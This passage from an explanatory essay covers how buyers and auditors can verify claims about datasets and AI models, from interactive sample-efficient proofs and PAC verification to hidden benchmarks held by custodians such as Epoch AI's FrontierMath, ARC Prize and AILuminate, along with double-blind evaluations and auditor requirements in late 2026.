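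| Yes-or-no answers per record | Possible outcomes (k) | With a seller's help (√k) | Alone (k / log k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 150 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1,000 | 76,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 33,000 | 52 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 million | 40 billion |

In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

1. The buyer draws a batch of records and sends them to the seller.
2. The seller labels each record with how common its outcome is in the dataset.
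3. The buyer draws a second batch and counts matches with the first. If the seller says that 400 outcomes each make up one in 100,000 records, then 2,500 new records should produce about 10 matches. If the outcomes are really more common than that, there will be too many matches.
4. A dishonest seller could make the errors cancel out, by labelling some outcomes as too common and others as too rare. Those labels would imply that the data are more predictable than they are, and a further test of the data's entropy exposes this.

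This greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but a record with 40 yes-or-no answers still requires about a million, and most real records contain far more information than that.

### Proving that data are far from uniform

The opposite claim, that a dataset is far from uniform, needs only a constant number of samples, however large k is. The protocol that Canonne and colleagues use resembles a blind taste test:

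1. The buyer secretly flips a coin.
2. If it lands heads, the buyer draws a real record from the dataset. If it lands tails, the buyer picks one of the k outcomes at random.
3. The buyer sends the result to the seller without saying where it came from.
4. The seller guesses whether it is real, and the buyer accepts if the guess is right.

Suppose a dataset contains customer messages on four topics: 40% are about billing, 40% about delivery, 10% about returns and 10% about anything else. The seller's best strategy is to guess "real" for billing and delivery and "random" for the other two. It is right about 80% of the real messages and 50% of the random ones, or 65% overall. In general, the best possible success rate is

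(1 + distance from uniform) / 2,

and the distance here is 0.3. If all four topics were equally common, nothing would distinguish a real topic from a random one, and the seller would be right half the time whatever it did.

The buyer could reliably separate 65% from 50% by playing 200 rounds and requiring at least 115 correct guesses. An honest seller would fail about 1% of the time, and a seller of uniform data would pass about 2%. The buyer needs only about 100 real records for this, and would need no more with a million topics if the distance were still 0.3.

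The buyer can't take the seller's role here because it doesn't know which topics are common. When the data was uniform, the seller had no such knowledge to demonstrate.

Herman and Rothblum had already pointed out in 2022 that an older protocol of this kind needs only one sample per round. Canonne and colleagues extend the idea in several directions, including secrecy. A seller who is right 65% of the time gradually reveals which outcomes are common. They therefore have the buyer combine several records into each puzzle, so that an honest seller can easily solve it and is almost always right. The buyer then learns almost nothing from the answers, because it already knows how its own coin landed. This guarantee holds only if the buyer follows the rules. A dishonest buyer could send records it chose itself to find out whether they are common in the seller's data.

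Another extension, probably more useful to a buyer, tests whether two columns of a dataset are related. Suppose a seller of drug trial records says that patients' recovery depended on their dose. The buyer draws two patients and sends the seller either one patient's dose and recovery, or one patient's dose with the other's recovery. The seller must say which kind of pair it received. If dose and recovery are unrelated, the seller can only guess.

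A fabricated dataset can pass these tests. Someone who invents a drug trial can easily invent a strong relationship between dose and recovery, and a buyer who samples the invented file will find that relationship.

### Two simpler checks

Many buyers have simpler questions, whose cost doesn't depend on k at all. Suppose a hospital wants to know how accurate a diagnostic model is for its own patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the error bounds for ZKAudit's film rankings, an estimate from n random cases is within ε of the true accuracy with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

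n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 3 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / (2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate, and the usual normal approximation gives about 1,070. If the seller advertises 90% and the model gets 84% of the 2,050 cases right, the hospital can be fairly sure that the true figure for its patients is between 81% and 87%. The hospital doesn't need a proof of the seller's benchmark score or any information about the training data, but the seller has to fix the model before seeing the cases.

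Finding fabricated records takes even fewer checks. Suppose 1% of a dataset's records are invented, and the buyer picks records at random and looks each one up in the original source, such as a clinic's own files. The chance that n checks find at least one invented record is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula as for an exchange's omitted customers. The buyer needs 299 checks for a 95% chance, or 2,995 if only 0.1% of the records are invented.

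This is vouching, so the buyer can draw the sample from the seller's file, but the lookup has to be independent because an accomplice may answer if the seller supplies the clinic's phone number.

Chiesa and Gur describe a protocol with similar arithmetic, in which the seller sends a list of every outcome that occurs in the data. For example, a seller might list every publisher whose articles it includes. If at least 1% of the articles come from unlisted publishers, a random sample of 299 articles has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Without the list, the buyer would need many more samples to estimate the number of publishers.

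### Checking that a model is close to the best possible

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the 80% with 2,050 labelled cases, but it is harder to tell whether 80% is good. The data may be so noisy that no model of this kind could do better, or another developer might easily have reached 95%.

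Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this problem PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. The buyer and seller agree on a class of models, and the buyer should accept a model h only if

error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any model in the class) + ε.

An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with high probability, and a dishonest one must have little chance of getting a worse model accepted. If the buyer knows that some model in the class is perfect, it only has to estimate the error of the proposed model h. Otherwise, it also needs evidence that no other model in the class does much better than h.

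A seller can sometimes provide that evidence. Suppose the class consists of rules that predict a loan default whenever the applicant's debt ratio is above some threshold t. The seller offers a rule with an 11% error and points out two facts about the population:

- 10% of applicants have a ratio below 0.3 and default.
- 10% have a ratio above 0.4 and repay.

If t is 0.3 or higher, the rule misses all the defaulters with ratios below 0.3. If t is lower, the rule wrongly predicts default for everyone with a ratio above 0.4 who repays. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 10%, so the seller's rule is within 1 percentage point of the best. The buyer can estimate the two percentages from its own samples, so it doesn't have to trust them.

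For more complicated classes, the number of samples depends on the VC dimension d, which is higher for more flexible classes. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a model matching every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. Learning a near-optimal model takes on the order of d/ε² samples. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of rules with d separate thresholds for which verification takes only about √d samples, although the accepted model's error may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. Shafer presents a version that removes the factor of two and takes on the order of √d/ε^2.5 samples.

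Verification can't take many fewer samples than that, because Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a lower bound on the order of √d/ε² for every class. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, verification takes about 10,000 samples and learning takes about a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class where verification takes about as many samples as learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses the trick of playing the honest seller to show that a protocol for verifying models also gives a way to test whether data match a reference distribution. Verification can therefore take few samples only where the corresponding test does.

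These results don't yet give the buyer of a large neural network a practical test, because the √d protocols apply to specially constructed threshold rules. The buyer would probably compare a few competing models on the same 2,050 cases instead.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that PAC verification, unlike a proof of training, can expose a model made worse by skewed training data, because buyers test the finished model on their own samples. A bank cannot use it to find out whether the seller trained on the bank's stolen records.

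The buyer can also supply the training data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a general protocol in which the buyer collects on the order of d/ε² labelled samples and sends them to the seller. The seller returns a model with a proof that it is nearly the best in the class on those samples. The buyer does less computation than if it trained the model itself, but needs just as much data. The input honesty problem doesn't arise between the two, because the seller didn't choose the inputs.

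### When an AI auditor has an independent route

All of these sample sizes are valid only if the samples come from the population the claim is about and the seller doesn't control how they are chosen. If the hospital lets the seller choose the 2,050 cases, it will get an accurate estimate of the model's performance only on the kind of cases the seller chose.

Canonne and colleagues point out that earlier protocols needed at least √k samples from the dataset on sale, so a seller who provided them would give away much of its data to each potential buyer. If a few samples are enough, the seller could commit to the dataset and let each buyer draw a few. But like the loan records that a nonce selects from a bank's committed pool, these samples describe only what the seller committed to. They can support a claim about the file itself, but they can't show that the file represents a country's patients.

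An auditor has a good way to check a dataset if it can observe the population directly, as a hospital can with its own patients. An unreleased model has no users to sample from yet.

Live usage logs look like an ideal source because they show what people really ask. But the developer stores them, so an auditor who requests 2,050 random conversations has to trust the developer to draw them fairly. There are a few ways around this:

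- A large customer, such as a bank whose employees use the chatbot, can keep its own logs and let the auditor draw from those. The results apply to that bank's use of the model.
- Users can donate their conversations. A sample of volunteers may differ from other users, and collecting more donations doesn't correct for that.
- A server with attested code could select one conversation in 1,000 at random as they arrive, and sign each selected one. With a million conversations a day, the auditor would have 2,050 in just over two days. It would also need evidence that all the traffic went through such servers.

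Someone would then have to judge whether the model's answers were right, which may cost more than collecting them.

As a proposal for future research, Canonne and colleagues suggest that a buyer with few samples could make them last longer by bluffing. In some rounds, the buyer would have no real sample but would send a question that looks the same as in the other rounds. A seller who gains from acceptance and can't tell the rounds apart would do best to answer honestly every time.

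### Keeping the buyer's samples private

The buyer's own samples may be confidential. In the coin-flip protocol, a hospital that used its patients' records as samples would send some of them to a seller it doesn't trust. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of the benefit remains if the buyer has to protect every record in its sample.

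Their standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes what anyone else sees. If X and X′ are samples that differ by one record, then for any set E of possible exchanges between buyer and seller,

P(E given X) ≤ e^η × P(E given X′) + δ,

where η and δ are small numbers, and smaller values mean more privacy. The exchange includes the buyer's final decision, since even a simple "accept" or "reject" can reveal something about the sample.

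Du and colleagues show that secret coin flips no longer help in protocols with one message each way when the buyer has s samples and η is at most about 1/√s (with a very small δ). For 200 samples, this limit is about 0.07, so one patient's record could change the probability of any exchange by at most about 7%. The buyer could do about as well by sending the seller only random numbers unrelated to its sample, because a message this private hardly depends on which records the buyer drew. A seller who knows the distribution could have predicted the message, so it can't work as a surprise test. Secret coin flips do help when privacy is much weaker.

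Protocols in which the buyer sends only random numbers can also save samples, but not as many. For properties such as entropy, the best known one needs on the order of k^(2/3) samples for k possible outcomes. With a million outcomes, that is about 10,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for Herman and Rothblum's protocol. A general method can make such protocols private, and it multiplies the number of samples by at most about 1/η. Du and colleagues found a method that needs fewer samples for properties like entropy, under a slightly looser form of privacy. Because of an error, they withdrew an earlier version's claims about private protocols that rely on cryptographic assumptions.

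Privacy is much easier to achieve for a plain accuracy test if the auditor has a copy of the model, because the auditor then sends the developer only the score. With 2,050 conversations, one conversation changes the score by at most about 0.05 percentage points. To get differential privacy with η = 0.1, the auditor can add random noise, typically about half a percentage point, which is small compared with the 3-point margin. If the developer won't hand over the model, the auditor has to send the developer the conversations or find a place outside the developer's control to run the test.

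## Hidden test sets held by a third party

A third party can also write the test, keep it secret and run it. How much this helps depends on how independent the third party is. The clearest example of the problem is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%, and featured the result in its marketing, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, a fact Epoch AI hadn't mentioned in November.

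Epoch AI explained the terms of its FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI only after critics complained. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has access to the problems and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those problems but not their solutions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

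Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. In a footnote to an updated paper, Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it told only those who asked. According to a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most of them seem to have believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

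### What a proof of the score would have shown

Suppose OpenAI had published its 25.2% with a flawless zero-knowledge proof, and Epoch AI had confirmed that the hash in the proof matched the real problem file. Nobody could then have accused OpenAI of miscounting or of dropping hard problems. But critics wanted to know whether OpenAI had made use of the problems and solutions before the test. A model that can solve 15% of such problems by itself, and has memorised the answers to 12% of the rest, scores

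15% + 0.12 × 85% = 25.2%,

and OpenAI could have proved that score just as easily. This example is hypothetical. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

A developer can also benefit from the problems without training on them. The LessWrong post repeats a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which usually means comparing versions of a model during development. Keeping the best-scoring version raises the score partly through luck, like publishing the best of 20 test runs. A proof of training wouldn't reveal this, because the problems would never appear in the training data.

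The holdout is more useful, since a model can't have memorised solutions that OpenAI never received. But 50 problems make a weak test. Suppose Epoch AI gave them to an honest model that solves 25.2% of new problems and to the model that really solves only 15%, and flagged any model that solved fewer than 10 of the problems. It would wrongly flag the honest model about 16% of the time and clear the other about 21% of the time.

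### Results on the held-out problems

Epoch AI later published separate scores for the two groups of problems. By then OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a harder expansion set. The figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

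| Model and set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction critics would expect, but the gaps in Tier 4 are in the opposite direction. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the Tiers 1–3 gap is about 7.5 points, so even a real 10-point advantage would usually not be statistically significant. The comparison also assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which could hide an advantage from access.

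Running the test can also expose the held-out problems. Epoch AI had technical trouble with GPT-5.2 Pro and ran it by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the text of all 48 problems, but not their solutions, to OpenAI's servers, including the 20 problems that Epoch AI was holding back.

### What has changed since

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Even with a proof, an earlier score would have counted right answers as mistakes wherever the answer key was wrong.

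OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI has conceded that this "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. It has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, to offer all AI companies access on equal terms, and to name its funders when it releases a benchmark.

Access matters less as scores approach 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that score comes from one run on the 41 remaining private problems, the model missed one, so it solved all, or all but one, of those whose solutions OpenAI never had.

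### ARC Prize and AILuminate

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which measures how often a model gives unsafe replies to hazardous prompts. Both keep some test items secret, but handle those items differently than Epoch AI does.

| | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI | AILuminate |
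|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the items | Expert mathematicians | Human puzzle designers | Several outside suppliers |
| Who sees the hidden items | Epoch AI and, for most of them, OpenAI | ARC Prize; the tested companies' servers receive the semi-private set | MLCommons, and whoever runs the model unless something prevents it |
| How models take the test | Epoch AI runs them, with up to a million tokens and a Python tool for each problem | ARC Prize runs them, usually through the company's own service | MLCommons sends the prompts, and its private grading models judge the replies |
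| Replacement | Corrections and removals after an audit | A new version roughly every year | A reserve of unused prompts |

ARC Prize keeps two test sets at different levels of secrecy. It uses the private set, which only a few trusted people can see, for a competition. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Since these tasks pass through the companies' servers, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain them, but admits that some may leak anyway. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a shrinking gap can indicate leakage. This check could miss a model that had learned both sets equally well.

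ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but gives donors no access to hidden tasks and no say over publication. It publishes a new model's results within 30 days of the model's release, and staff with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about that company. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result.

Such a rule on publication can make selective reporting easier to spot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a top score of 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI advertises the 99.9%, but anyone can look up the 62.7%. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet ARC Prize lists costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for these runs, so its posted rules don't always match what it does.

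According to MLCommons, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for each language. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them into the two sets. Developers can use the practice prompts to improve their models, but only results from the official test may carry the MLCommons name. Because both sets come from the same suppliers, tuning a model on the practice prompts will probably also raise its official score. The model may improve less on hazardous requests the suppliers didn't think of.

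According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the group that develops AILuminate includes Amazon and Anthropic, which make the kind of models that AILuminate tests. Their engineers know a lot about how models fail, but a buyer would want to know whether anyone from a tested company had seen the hidden prompts.

### What a custodian has to supply

A custodian is useful only if people have good reasons to trust it more than the developer. It needs to give them the following:

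| Duty | What could happen without it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the developer | The developer influences which questions go into the test. | Representative |
| A record of who wrote and checked each item | Someone passes off copied or machine-written questions as experts' work. | Genuine |
| A log of who has had access | A model scores well on questions it has seen, and readers expect the same on new ones. | Representative |
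| A commitment published before testing | Someone drops questions or rewrites answers after seeing the results. | Complete and genuine |
| A rule for which results to release | A company publishes its best run and hides the rest. | Complete (the list of results) |
| Replacement of exposed items | The questions spread into training data, and scores rise without any gain in ability. | Representative |

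Epoch AI's main failures with FrontierMath were a lack of independence and poor disclosure of who had access. It did well on some other duties, since it runs the test itself and publishes its prompt, its code and the number of problems it has corrected.

Cryptography makes some of these duties easier to check. The custodian can commit to each question separately and publish the root of a hash tree over the commitments. When it retires a question, it can reveal that question and let critics confirm it was in the test, while the others stay secret. Each entry in the access log can include a hash of the previous entry, so that once the custodian publishes the latest hash, nobody can delete an earlier entry without being detected. The custodian can also prove that it marked the answers against the committed key.

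An access log contains only what was recorded, so it won't show that an employee photographed the screen. The custodian also has to find good authors, check their answers and decide what the test should cover, and it can't prove any of this work because none of it is a computation.

### Tests in which neither side reveals its secret

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for testing a secret model on a secret benchmark. In three of its five arrangements, everyone trusts the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or an outside party to run the test. Of the other two, one uses a trusted execution environment and the other uses secure multi-party computation, in which two parties exchange encrypted messages to compute a result without showing each other their inputs.

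Rajore and colleagues tried three of these with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 5,153 test items:

| Who or what runs the test | Time per item | Total data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Protected graphics processor | 0.0535 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

The protected processor was only about 1% slower, a far smaller slowdown than that of the enclave in *Attestable Audits*, which had no graphics processor. Multi-party computation was about 230 times slower and sent nearly 39 gigabytes per item. The tested version also relies on both sides following the protocol.

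A secret benchmark may be a bad one, so Rajore and colleagues also propose a way to audit it. The owner commits to every item, and the auditor then inspects a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for a buyer looking for fabricated records. If 95% of the items are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

An audit of this kind would almost certainly have exposed FrontierMath's errors. If 42% of the problems were faulty, the chance that 10 random ones were all sound is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But the errors were small and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, so an auditor who skims 10 problems may pass them all.

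The simplest version of the audit assumes that the benchmark's owner may have done poor work but won't try to deceive the auditor. The commitments prevent the owner from swapping items after learning which ones the auditor picked, but the owner could still show the auditor a good dataset and use a bad one in the test. Rajore and colleagues therefore want either the owner to prove that the audit and the test used the same committed file, or the protected hardware to check this.

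Even then, the test depends on the owner's honesty about anything an auditor can't see by inspecting items one at a time. Before committing to the test set, an owner who dislikes a company could discard every question that company's model answers well, and each remaining question would pass inspection. The owner could also send the questions to a company it favours. OpenAI got its access to FrontierMath through a contract, so encrypting the test run wouldn't have prevented it.

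*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the first such test of a proprietary model from a leading developer, in which Google took part in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on previously unused AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights went into protected hardware. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material.

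*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test run on an Nvidia processor in Google's own cloud. AVERI couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, so Google couldn't check AVERI's grading. Because the test ran in Google's cloud, AVERI had to trust Google not to tamper with the machine. A neutral data centre would have been a better place for the test, though Google would then have had to trust someone else with its encrypted weights.

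### Objections to custodians

A custodian needs money, and AI companies are the most willing to pay for tests. The custodian may avoid embarrassing a company that funds it, even if nobody asks it to. Disclosing who funds the custodian helps readers discount the results, and a shared fund that many companies pay into would make it less dependent on any one of them. Companies could also rotate their auditors, so that no auditor expects to keep a client for long. But each new auditor who sees the questions adds another way for them to leak, as would each extra hardware platform.

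Split custody reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose three custodians each write and hold 200 questions, and a model can answer 60% of them without a leak. If one custodian leaks its questions and the model gets all of them right, its scores will be about 60%, 60% and 100%, which makes the leak obvious. A more careful developer might make the model answer only 70% of the leaked questions correctly. That would be harder to notice, but it would raise the overall score by only about 3 points. Split custody doesn't help if all three custodians hire the same contractor to write their questions.

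Custodians can also write poor tests in good faith. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the paper, so the problem, though genuine, didn't measure what its author intended.

Secrecy makes such faults harder to find, which seems to me the most serious of these objections.

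FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for 19 months, while companies quoted scores from the flawed benchmark. Outsiders could inspect only the few problems that Epoch AI had published. Publishing a test set lets anyone check it for faults, but doesn't guarantee that they are all removed. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months, and critics still found leaked questions and wrong answers in it.

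Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise. The custodian publishes each set of questions after retiring it, and critics can then check the questions against the original commitment. Critics may find errors too late to help a buyer who has already chosen a model, so this works best if the custodian replaces its questions often. Frequent replacement costs more, and scores on different sets are hard to compare unless the custodian also runs some older models on the new questions.

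Some tests don't need secret answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a list of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. A model has to produce a proof that a computer can check, and it can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist when it was trained. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the test's budget of $300 per problem, and three more in extra attempts with larger budgets, which Epoch AI reported separately from the score. This approach suits mathematics, but a computer can't check in the same way whether a medical answer is right or a reply is harmful.

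### Outside auditors in December 2026

Testing by outside custodians is still mostly voluntary in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology offers to test models on hidden data in a closed environment it runs, according to its *AITE FAQ*, but developers choose whether to take part.

On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what standards they must meet.

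There appears to be no published rule on whether these auditors can bring their own secret questions, draw their own samples from training data and usage logs, or test models that a company keeps for internal use. If each company decides what its auditor examines, the audits could resemble the reserve reports for which an exchange's management chose the procedures.

In Google's pilot, AVERI tested a model without seeing its weights, which weakens one common reason for limiting access. But an auditor can't use protected hardware to discover a dataset or a failed test that the company never put on it. To find those, the auditor would need the right to search the company's records and question its staff.
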